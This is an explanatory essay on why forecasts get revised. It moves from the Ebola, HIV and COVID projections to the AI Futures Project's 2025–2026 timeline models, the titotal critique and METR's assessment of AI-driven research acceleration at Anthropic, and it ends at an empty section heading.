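In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected about 550,000 Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. CDC's *Questions and Answers* makes clear that this assumed no additional interventions and no change in people's behaviour. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) later compared the projections for 27 December with the reported totals:

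| | Projected | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

CDC's projection for Liberia described what would happen if nothing changed. It was 28 times too high as a forecast, but because a great deal did change, the outcome doesn't show whether the model was right.

Part of the gap could come from the assumed shape of growth. The *generalised growth equation*, which *Is it growing exponentially fast* applies to the early phase of epidemics, is

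dC/dt = rC^p

C is the total number of cases so far, r sets the pace, and p sets the shape. If p = 1, growth is exponential. If p = 0, the number of new cases per day stays constant. (A value above 1 would give faster-than-exponential growth, which some forecasters expect from AI.) For p below 1, the solution is

C(t) = [r(1 − p)t + C₀^(1−p)]^(1/(1−p))

Suppose that an outbreak grows from 100 cases to 800 in 60 days. An exponential curve fits those two counts with r = 0.0347, and a curve with p = 0.9 fits them with r = 0.0611:

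| Day | p = 1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 200 | 210 |
| 40 | 400 | 419 |
| 60 | 800 | 800 |
| 120 | 6,400 | 4,470 |
| 180 | 51,200 | 19,400 |
| 240 | 409,600 | 69,700 |

For the first two months the curves are never more than about 5% apart, too close to distinguish using case counts. After eight months one total is almost six times the other. With p = 0.9, the percentage growth rate falls by about a fifth each time the total grows tenfold, so the doubling time lengthens from 18 days at the start to 35 days at the end. The example assumes no intervention and no increase in caution. Growth can slow this way simply because a disease spreads through close contact, as Ebola does, and patients' families and carers overlap. *GrowthPredict* gives this as a reason to expect slower-than-exponential growth.

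The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much the shape of the growth curve mattered in 2014. The CDC expected about 8,000 cases by 30 September, and reaching 550,000 by 20 January would require cases to double every 18 days. If growth had started at that rate but followed p = 0.9, the January total would have been about 270,000. This small change in the exponent halves the projection, but the result is still many times the actual number of cases.

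A lower p can't explain the rest, because under the model new cases per day, rC^p, never fall while C is rising, and in West Africa they did fall. *Understanding Ebola* cites United Nations figures that each patient infected about 1.4 others in September and fewer than one by December. Either something reduced transmission, or the virus was running out of people to infect in the communities it had reached.

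CDC credited new treatment units, home care kits, community education and major changes in behaviour. It is hard to say how much each contributed, since they happened at about the same time and the education was meant to change behaviour. In Sierra Leone, reported cases exceeded the projection, so a model that always exaggerates growth can't be the whole explanation.

A model's structure can also affect estimates of present conditions. *Understanding Ebola* lists three estimates of how many people each patient in Sierra Leone infected early on: 2.53, 2.02 and 1.4. The lowest came from a model in which people mix in clusters instead of at random.

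### The HIV estimate of 2007

UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS, estimated that 39.5 million people were living with HIV in 2006 and 33.2 million in 2007. When it applied its new methods to 2006, it got 32.7 million, according to aidsmap's *UNAIDS reduces estimate of global HIV prevalence to 33 million*. The revision therefore lowered the 2006 estimate by 6.8 million. With the same methods used for both years, the estimated number of people with HIV rose by 0.5 million rather than falling by 6.3 million.

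New measurements caused much of the cut. India's estimate fell from 5.7 million to 2.5 million after a household survey that tested more than 100,000 people, and this drop made up nearly half of the global revision. India had also increased its monitoring sites from 155 in 1998 to 1,120 in 2006. India, Angola, Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria and Zimbabwe together accounted for 70% of the change, according to amfAR, an AIDS research foundation.

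UNAIDS also changed some of its assumptions. Countries without household surveys relied on tests of pregnant women at clinics, and amfAR's *UNAIDS Report Shows HIV/AIDS Stabilizing at High Levels* reports that new mathematical assumptions lowered the estimates for those countries. UNAIDS now assumed that the rate among all adults was about 80% of the rate at clinics, so a clinic rate of 10% would give an estimate of 8% for all adults.

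UNAIDS also raised its estimate of how long people survive without treatment from 9 years to 11, which mainly affected its estimates of new infections and deaths. In a stable epidemic without treatment, the number of people with HIV is roughly the number of new infections per year multiplied by the average survival time. If 33 million people have HIV, a survival time of 9 years implies 3.7 million new infections a year, and 11 years implies 3 million.

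Data therefore probably lowered the total more than assumptions did, although 70% is not an exact measure of the data's share. New assumptions may also have affected the estimates for the six countries, and the 80% ratio presumably came from comparing clinics with household surveys.

### Hospital demand in Imperial College's report

Imperial College London's report of 16 March 2020 is a clearer case of data changing a conclusion while the equations for transmission stayed the same. It argued that Britain needed to suppress the epidemic, not just slow it. The researchers had reached this view only in the preceding days, partly because patient data from Italy and the UK had roughly doubled their estimate of the demand for intensive care. The revision mattered most when assessing milder measures, because an uncontrolled epidemic would have overwhelmed hospitals under either estimate.

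In 2021 Edeling and colleagues tested how much the parameters mattered in CovidSim, the simulation behind the report. They kept its structure fixed and found that 19 of its 940 parameters had the most influence on the results. Uncertainty about those 19 could grow about threefold in the projected deaths. They concluded that varying the parameters was not enough, because the structure and the assumed policies were uncertain too.

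### Warning signs before each change

The best places to test IHME's bell curve were those already past their peak. The model predicted 335 deaths in Italy on 10 April and 281 on 11 April, but the country reported 570 and 619. Its forecasts for Spain on the same days were also far too low. These errors are more informative than a missed interval on a single day because they occur at the same stage of the epidemic and in the same direction.

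In the United States, the wider intervals made the problem harder to see. Marchant and colleagues found that from 17 April until the end of the month, the model usually predicted too few deaths for the next day, yet its next-day intervals contained the actual death counts for 94% to 100% of locations. Someone who checked only the intervals would have thought the model was working well, because the problem showed in the direction of the errors.

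IHME itself had noticed the slow declines. When it raised its forecast from 67,641 to 74,073 deaths in late April, it said that peaks were flatter than expected and that deaths were not falling very quickly afterwards, GeekWire reported. But it kept the fitted curve, and two days later the forecast fell to 72,433. By the evening of 30 April, Johns Hopkins University had counted 62,951 deaths, so the forecast allowed fewer than 9,500 more by August. The count had risen by almost 2,500 since the previous afternoon. At that pace the country would pass the August forecast in less than a week, so the forecast required deaths to decline extremely fast, which nobody had yet seen.

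For Ebola, the warning sign was a lengthening doubling time. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a line that bends downwards suggests a p below 1 or falling transmission. Althaus (2014), in *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV)*, found no decline in transmission in Liberia up to the end of August. By the end of October, Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014), in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, saw some evidence that growth there was slowing. The bend could not show whether the model had the wrong form or people had changed their behaviour, but it was reason enough to stop extrapolating the earlier rate.

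The warning about India's HIV estimate came from the household survey, which was separate from the clinic data. Before UNAIDS published its revision, KFF Health News' *Number of HIV/AIDS Cases in India Might Be Lower Than Current Estimates* described early results from the survey's fieldwork, which had ended the year before. They suggested between two and three million infections, about half the official figure. More data from the monitored clinics might never have revealed the error, because the pregnant women who attended them were not typical of the whole adult population.

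## How the AI Futures Project's forecast moved by up to five years in 2025

UNAIDS learned from a household survey that its figure for India was wrong, but nobody can yet check a forecast of fully automated coding against the event. When the AI Futures Project revised its forecast in 2025, most of the change came from people finding faults in the model. With the median parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, the date for a superhuman coder (SC) moved from January 2027 in the April model to December 2031 in the December model.

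### The April 2025 model

The time-horizon version of the April model counts progress in "2024-months". Each is the amount of AI progress that one month brought at the pace of 2024. The model works out how many of them separate current AI from SC, and then how fast AI companies will get through them. With the median values that Lifland and Jurkovic give for Lifland, the calculation goes roughly like this:

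- The time horizon has to grow from 15 minutes to ten working years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, this takes 37 months.
- An AI with that horizon may still be too slow or too expensive to count as SC. Fixing this adds 4 months, for a total of 41.
- AI assistance speeds up software research, which accounts for half of all progress in the model. The multiplier on that half rises from 1.1 to 8.5 by the time SC arrives. The other half, growth in computing power, gets no speed-up.
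- Companies have better AIs in-house than the public ones that METR tests, so the model subtracts 1.2 months.

Total progress runs at (1 + 1.1) / 2 = 1.05 times the 2024 pace at the start and (1 + 8.5) / 2 = 4.75 times at the end. The 41 months of progress then take about 21 calendar months, which puts SC around the end of 2026, close to the published date. AI assistance cuts the wait roughly in half, so the forecast depends heavily on the AI multiplier.

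If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the remaining 77 months of progress take about 40 calendar months. The project's own run with a constant doubling time reached superhuman coder (SC) in September 2028.

### The December 2025 model

Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, interviewed Lifland about both models. The newer one measures progress by *effective compute*:

E = C · S

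C is the computing power used to train the leading AI, and S is software efficiency, which rises as better algorithms and data get more out of the same chips. The time horizon depends on the logarithm of E, not on the date, so it grows more slowly if companies buy fewer chips than expected. Lifland told Filan that he expects such a slowdown unless AI automates a lot of research first, because neither spending on chips nor hiring can keep growing at the recent pace.

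The horizon curve shows how much effective compute an AI needs to reach the horizon for full coding automation. Its shape is much the same as before. Measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, each doubling of the horizon takes a constant fraction of what the previous doubling took. Lifland's median for this fraction is 0.92, compared with 0.9 in the old model's fast case. He now gives about 90% probability to doublings that get easier, up from 45%.

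Most of the new equations describe how software efficiency grows. They separate coding from *research taste*, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Coding labour L and the computing power available for experiments, K, together determine how many experiments a company can run:

X = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The model first adjusts K and L for diminishing returns. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and ρ is slightly negative, so coders cannot fully replace computers. If K stays fixed and L becomes infinite, the second term disappears and X reaches a ceiling, because a company that can write any program instantly still has to wait for its experiments to run. Lifland recalled that unlimited coding labour would speed up software research by a factor of about 15.

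Three more relations complete the loop:

research effort = research taste · X

research stock Q = all research effort so far, added up

S ∝ Q^(1/β)

Doubling research taste doubles the value of the same experiments. The parameter β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A tenfold gain in software efficiency requires the research stock to grow by a factor of 10^β. Lifland estimates β by starting the simulation in the 2010s and matching it to the progress that followed. Higher software efficiency raises E, which improves the AIs' coding and research taste, and this increases research effort again.

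After coding is fully automated, time horizons no longer drive the results. Progress then depends mainly on research taste, first to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can replace all the human researchers at an AI company, and then to superintelligence.

### Where the five years came from

The AI Futures Project published a breakdown of the change in Lifland's median-parameter run. The classification in the last column follows the categories used for the other cases:

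| Change | Delay to SC | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker speed-ups from AI before SC | about 2 years | Structure, including a bug fix |
| Experiment compute as an input to research | about 1 year | Structure |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year | Input projections |
| Slower observed growth in 80% time horizons | 0.6 years | Data |
| Other parameter estimates | about 0.4 years | Parameters set by judgement |

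By this count, changes to the model's structure moved the forecast by about three years, and new data moved it by 0.6 years. This fits the group's statement that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

Some of the assignments are debatable. The first row combines two faults, one of which concerns how the multiplier rises from its starting value to its value at SC. Half of that fault comes from a bug and half from choosing a different curve. Nobody has measured speed-ups that large, so a critic could reasonably call the choice of curve a judgement about parameters.

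The reasons the project gives for the third row, such as limits on investment and chip production, were already familiar in April, though the row could count partly as data if the new projections also reflected news about chips or hiring. The old model already assumed that growth in compute and staff would slow, but only from 2028 or 2029. Slower growth late in the decade can't affect a run that reaches SC in January 2027, so part of the one-year delay in this row probably arises only because the other changes had already pushed the date back. The published list gives one rounded figure per change and doesn't show such interactions.

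Even the 0.6-year shift attributed to new data depends on the choice of measure. The model uses the length of tasks at which AIs succeed 80% of the time, which had grown more slowly than Lifland's earlier medians implied. Claude Opus 4.5 had recently done well at the 50% level, but the breakdown leaves out that result.

The size of the revision also depends on which old run is used for comparison. The steady-doubling run reached SC in September 2028, only 3.25 years before the new date. The project preferred the five-year comparison because doublings also get easier in the new median run. If the comparison starts from steady doubling, the switch to ever-easier doublings counts as another structural change, which moves SC 20 months earlier. The net effect of structure is then only about 1.3 years, which is still about twice the effect of the data but less than half of the revision.

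In the full simulations, the two models' medians were also about five years apart, and the new model gave a 9% chance that SC would arrive before the old model's median.

### Two mistakes about AI assistance

The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research and stayed at that level, software would improve twice as fast for ever. This ignores diminishing returns. Suppose that research effort doubles every year, so the stock of past research doubles too, and that each doubling of the stock doubles software efficiency. Then an AI arrives that permanently doubles research effort. The table shows how many times software efficiency has doubled since then:

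| Years after the AI arrives | No AI | With AI, old assumption | With AI, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.81 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.91 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.95 |

When the AI arrives, software initially improves twice as fast under either assumption. But with diminishing returns, the yearly gain soon falls back towards one doubling, because the company has used up the easier ideas sooner. The AI eventually puts software only one year ahead of schedule. To keep progress at twice the old rate, the AI's contribution would have to double every year.

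Lifland gave Filan the extreme example of an AI that speeds up research a millionfold, which would make enormous progress today but achieve very little if algorithms were already close to their limits. Lifland had added a first version of this correction to the model in May 2025, and it caused most of that month's revision.

The other mistake is the bug that made the code interpolate the whole research multiplier instead of its excess over 1. Lifland had wanted to use the excess because he thought that going from a 10% speed-up to 20% was about as hard as going from 20% to 40%. Both formulas also work backwards in time, as the first row shows:

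| Progress from the present to SC | Intended multiplier | Multiplier in the code |
|---|---|---|
| −25% (in the past) | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| 75% | 3.55 | 5.10 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

With the intended formula, the 41 months of progress in the fast case take about 27 calendar months instead of 21. With steady doubling, 77 months of progress take about 50 instead of 40. The bug therefore shortened the forecast by five or six months in the fast case and about ten with steady doubling, so its effect interacted with the shape of growth. The project's figure of nine months is for the median of all the simulations, which mix different shapes of growth.

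### titotal's critique

The coding error came to light because a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal ran the April model backwards in a long critique published in June 2025. Using Jurkovic's parameters, titotal got a research multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022. A value below 1 would mean that AI assistance had slowed research, but Jurkovic thought that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

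Lifland and Kokotajlo first said that the critique would not move their overall median significantly, but later added that it might. Their group published its full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, in December. It traces the impossible values to the bug. To test the corrected formula, the group collected six people's estimates of the research speedup from earlier AIs before comparing them with the model's values for the past. The match was rough but within the uncertainty of the estimates.

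This test was easy to run because it needed no new AI or measurements. The group could have run it before publication, and accepts in its reply that doing so would have exposed the bug.

titotal's main objection was to the assumption that doublings keep getting shorter. The April curve becomes infinite after 45 months even if current AIs can only do tasks that take humans a nanosecond. The reply answers that the ease of a doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. That is a sensible way to use the equation, but it means that users can't change the starting horizon on its own and trust the result.

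titotal also fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's horizons. They matched the past almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data. It defended ever-shorter doublings with two arguments that don't depend on the fit:

- Since horizons are measured in human working time, an AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and an exponential never gets there.
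- Long tasks mostly require general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes. Improving these helps with many long tasks at once, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge.

These arguments support faster growth at some point, but they are weak evidence about when it begins. An AI could also be better than every human and still fail more often as tasks get longer, in which case its horizon would stay finite. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* considers this possible but less likely. Lifland's intuition was that the speedup becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months. He wrote down how hard he thought various doublings were before checking what this implied for the equation, and then found the equation too aggressive at short horizons. He kept it because he found no equally simple equation that fitted better.

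Fixing the bug made the fast-growth curve match the past much better, but the reply attributes this largely to luck. The better match doesn't make up for the missing evidence, because METR has few early data points, those points are noisy, and the group gives little weight to the oldest AIs.

Several of titotal's other points led to changes:

- The April model used a fixed 10% reduction for each doubling time. Lifland had already added uncertainty about this number in May.
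- The benchmarks-and-gaps version appeared to rely on a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. In fact the forecasters had entered their own estimates of when AIs would master the test. The group defended such adjustments but dropped RE-Bench from the new model.
- A widely shared graph of *AI 2027*'s time horizons did not come from the model. The group later found that the graph had a bug of its own, and apologised.

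Because of the error, the graph's curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's central path, which made the scenario harder to confirm. New AIs that matched the curve were therefore doing better than the model had predicted.

The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The corrections they prompted, together with a few small fixes of the group's own, moved the median for SC from August 2027 to November 2029 without any new results from AI. This 27-month shift matches the 18-month revision of May plus nine months for the bug. The chance of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

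The two sides still disagreed about what such a model should be used for. titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so many parameters and so little empirical support, since METR had only 11 data points. The reply argues that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who decides to go to law school, for example, is assuming that AI won't soon make the degree worthless. Both positions are compatible with using the model as one input among several, which is how Lifland and Kokotajlo used it.

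### A slower takeoff

The December model also changed the forecast for takeoff, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence. The old method split this period into stages. For each stage, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without the new AI's help, then divided that time by the speed-up the AI would provide. In a rough example that Lifland gave Filan, a stage that takes humans three years takes 0.6 years at five times the speed. Dividing by the speed-up here doesn't repeat the mistake about diminishing returns, because the human estimate already refers to research at that stage.

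The new method asks whether progress can keep accelerating through better research taste alone, with no extra compute and no further gains in coding. Suppose that each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves research taste by a factor of 10^m. The same gain requires 10^β times as much accumulated research. If m is larger than β, each improvement more than pays for the next one, and progress speeds up. The time that each doubling of uplift takes, divided by the time for the previous doubling, is

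b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With Lifland's medians, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, which gives b = 1.2. In the old model b was about 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, the first four take these times:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model (b = 0.7) | 6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 15 months |
| New model (b = 1.2) | 6 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 10.4 | 32 months |

In the old model, all later doublings would fit into the first 20 months, however many there were, but in the new model's median case each doubling takes longer than the one before.

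For this simplified case, both models have the same formula. The change from 0.7 to 1.2 comes from lowering the estimate of m/β from about 2 to 0.8. Lifland had derived the old ratio from a guess about how long humans would take to get from SC to SAR. He based the new one on surveys about how much better the top researchers at AI companies are than typical ones, and on data about how quickly AIs had moved from typical to top human performance at other tasks. This part of the revision is therefore closer to re-estimating a parameter than to changing an equation, although the new structure determined which evidence he looked for.

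The uncertainty is large. Successive doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the old model. Among the simulations that reach SC in 2027, 35% have a lower b than the old median. If coding automation arrives early, research probably responds strongly to AI assistance, which also makes a fast takeoff more likely.

The new model also lets computing power grow during takeoff, which the old one did not. Progress is therefore faster than a b of 1.2 would suggest, and a run may still reach superintelligence within several years even if research taste alone can't sustain the acceleration.

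### What the forecasters themselves believed

The forecasters' own medians moved less than the model's output. The AI Futures Project has published a dated history of their forecasts for human-level AI, now defined as TED-AI. It treats a year without a month as the middle of that year:

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's date for SC, Lifland's median parameters | January 2027 | December 2031 | 4.9 years |
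| Lifland's own median for TED-AI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's own median for TED-AI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |

Lifland's forecast for coding automation also moved by less than the model's, although the milestones differ. It went from 2030 for SC to mid-2032 for the somewhat easier Automated Coder (AC). In April he had already set his date later than the model's, so he had allowed for part of the correction before anyone found the errors. He still kept a margin in December, but made it smaller because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

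He adjusted takeoff in the other direction. His version of the model gave a 43% chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within three years, and he raised this to 60%, mainly to allow for the kinds of automation the model leaves out.

Lifland's revisions are clearer support than Kokotajlo's for the claim that modelling outweighed evidence. Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, citing corrections to the old model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved it to 2035 in November because of early results from the new model. Kokotajlo's forecast had reached the end of 2029 by August, well before the new model was finished, and in November he said that events were running somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

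In January 2026, some newspapers made the revision look larger by comparing the old mode, 2027, with the new median-parameter run, which put superintelligence in 2034. That comparison gives a seven-year delay, about twice the change in Lifland's median for TED-AI and almost three times the change in Kokotajlo's. Some reports also implied that the group had been confident about 2027.

The AI Futures Project admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. To reduce confusion, it changed its website to show Kokotajlo's parameters by default. In a reader discussion, the group said it had written to each publication. Only one replied, denying that its article contained any mistake.

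Kokotajlo still had doubts about the new model's reliance on time horizons. With his parameters, the model reached AC in 2029, but switching to steady doubling moved the date to 2034, about as large a change as the whole revision made in Lifland's run. He would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift. Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives in August 2026. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought AI progress on benchmarks would more likely than not slow within a year or two, and said he would shorten his timelines if it didn't.

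## What the evidence of 2026 did to the revised forecast

AI progress on benchmarks didn't slow in 2026, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier in April, August and November. New measurements caused most of the change in April. In August a large change to the model's structure made little difference, and in November an outside assessment of one company moved the dates sharply.

### Faster time horizons in April

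In April, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

Only Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon that AC requires, from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new pace of one doubling every four months, so it explains perhaps a third of his shift. Lifland's date moved at least as far without this change. He had cut his doubling time by 18%. If the whole wait for AC shrinks in proportion, a six-year wait shortens by 13 months, more than half of his shift. The April revision therefore came mostly from new data, although both forecasters chose their doubling times by judgement.

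The AI Futures Project also mentioned evidence that the model had no input for. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still expected automated AI research sooner than the group did, and the group gave their opinions a little weight.

### A new structure in August with similar dates

In August, Lifland and colleagues began to use coding uplift and revenue, as well as time horizons, to set the effective compute that AC requires. Each forecaster chose weights for the three methods. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030, both about half a year earlier than in April. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029. The ranges were still very wide. Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after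 October 2070.

All three methods gave similar dates for AC. This is close to a side-by-side run, because only the method for setting the threshold changes. The agreement left the group "somewhat more confident". But it tests only the threshold. The three methods share the equations for how AI speeds up research, so an error there would shift all three dates together.

The uplift figures were also uncertain. Kokotajlo's median estimate of current coding uplift was 2, a compromise between sources that differed widely. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour.

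Another change to the model's structure made very fast takeoffs less likely. The model now simulates the training run a company needs before it can benefit from better software.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's AIs. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

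The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared the growth of Anthropic's scores since October 2025 with their growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
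| Estimate using all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Range that would not surprise METR | 1.3–3 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one statistical analysis. Other reasonable analyses give results well below the interval, and so does including all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, which would make some of the acceleration an artefact, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

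Including the newest internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI). METR's data count against the view, arguable from the public models alone, that progress jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos model and then continued at the old rate. But a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well, according to dprkay (2026), who redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*. The difference matters for a forecast because a steeper slope continues, unlike a one-time jump.

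METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, though it thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could speed up its competitors. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other forecasters therefore have one public measurement, the benchmark index, and a judgement about its cause from people who saw more of the evidence.

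### From "twice as fast" to 1.7

Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's report implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. Progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate exceeds that rate by 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the excess:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three the group had published less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7 by November. But the size of the surprise depends on METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3, the AI-driven part would be 1.24, within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year. At the high end, it would be 2.6.

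For AI to accelerate progress by a factor of 1.7, it must speed up the researchers themselves by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works through the steps for a full doubling of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

- If training compute and better software each supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast, since (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. If software supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough.
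- If labour and experiment compute matter equally for software research and experiment compute stays on its old path, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures, Cotra uses a software speed-up of 2 to 3, which implies a labour speed-up of 4 to 9.
- Because of diminishing returns, keeping up the pace takes ever more labour. After several months of acceleration, Cotra's rough estimate is a labour speed-up of 10.

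Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 from internal models. The first two steps convert the AI-driven 1.7 alone into about 2.4 for software (with equal shares) and nearly 6 for labour, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Kokotajlo's August figure of 2 covered only coding, so it isn't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

### Keeping only the simulations that fit

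To update the forecast quickly, Lifland and colleagues kept the existing model's equations and parameter distributions, ran many simulations, and discarded those in which the AI-driven acceleration did not match METR's estimate.

As an invented example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 simulations have weak feedback from AI to research, and 9 of them match the new observation. The other 100 have strong feedback, and 27 of them match. Keeping only the matches leaves 36 simulations, or 3.6% of the total. The share with strong feedback rises from 10% to 75%, so the remaining simulations reach later milestones much sooner.

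The filtered model gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The group compared this with several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered model | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of AIs' research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of software research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
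| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertain parameters, and the two for uplift per ECI point depend on how much AI was already helping a year earlier. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies takeoff, has a separate toy model that implies SAR in 2027 if software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration.

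Filtering counts as a data revision, but the new observation is a benchmark trend multiplied by METR's guess about causes, not a plain measurement. Another forecaster could therefore accept the trend and still reject the 1.7 figure.

Filtering also can't reveal a missing mechanism, because every surviving simulation uses the same equations. Suppose a forecaster had given a 5% chance that the model lacked an important mechanism, and that a model with this mechanism would have made the observation 50% likely. The existing model made it 3.6% likely. The chance that something is missing is now

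0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.036) = 42%

An observation this surprising is therefore evidence against the model's structure as well as evidence about its parameters, so the filtered result is less reliable than its neat derivation makes it look.

In the median surviving simulation, AIs already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The model rarely reaches 1.7 without good taste, which also brings SAR closer. If the real acceleration came mainly from coding, AIs may have worse taste than the filtered model implies, and SAR would be further away. The simple extrapolation of research taste usually starts from a lower level, which is one reason its dates are later.

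The group also tried requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November. This moved the dates later, since simulations that pass only the November test tend to grow even faster.

### The forecasts by milestone

The November update weighs these methods and reports that all its forecasters thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The table gives the forecasters' own medians, except where it states a probability. The TED-AI dates for April 2026 are the January dates minus a year and a half.

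| Date of forecast | Forecaster | SC | AC | SAR | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | – | – | – | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2030 | – | – | 2031 |
| July 2025 | Lifland | – | – | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | – | – | – | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | – | Late 2029 | – | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | – | 2032 | – | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | – | Mid-2028 | – | About mid-2029 |
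| April 2026 | Lifland | – | Mid-2030 | – | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | – | November 2027 | End of 2028 | – |
| August 2026 | Halstead | – | January 2029 | – | – |
| August 2026 | Lifland | – | January 2030 | – | – |
| November 2026 | All authors | – | – | Probably 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) clarified in a later note to *AI 2027* that the year in the title was the mode, not a median, which is why 2027 doesn't appear in the first rows.

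By November 2026, Lifland's forecast was earlier than his original one. His median for SC in April 2025 was 2030, and he now expected the more demanding SAR in 2027. Kokotajlo's forecast roughly returned to where it started, since an even chance of TED-AI before 2028 would be slightly earlier than his original median. The August forecasts are explicitly conditional on development proceeding as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates in the last rows are too early for someone who expects a pause or strict regulation.

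### Why the model was surprised

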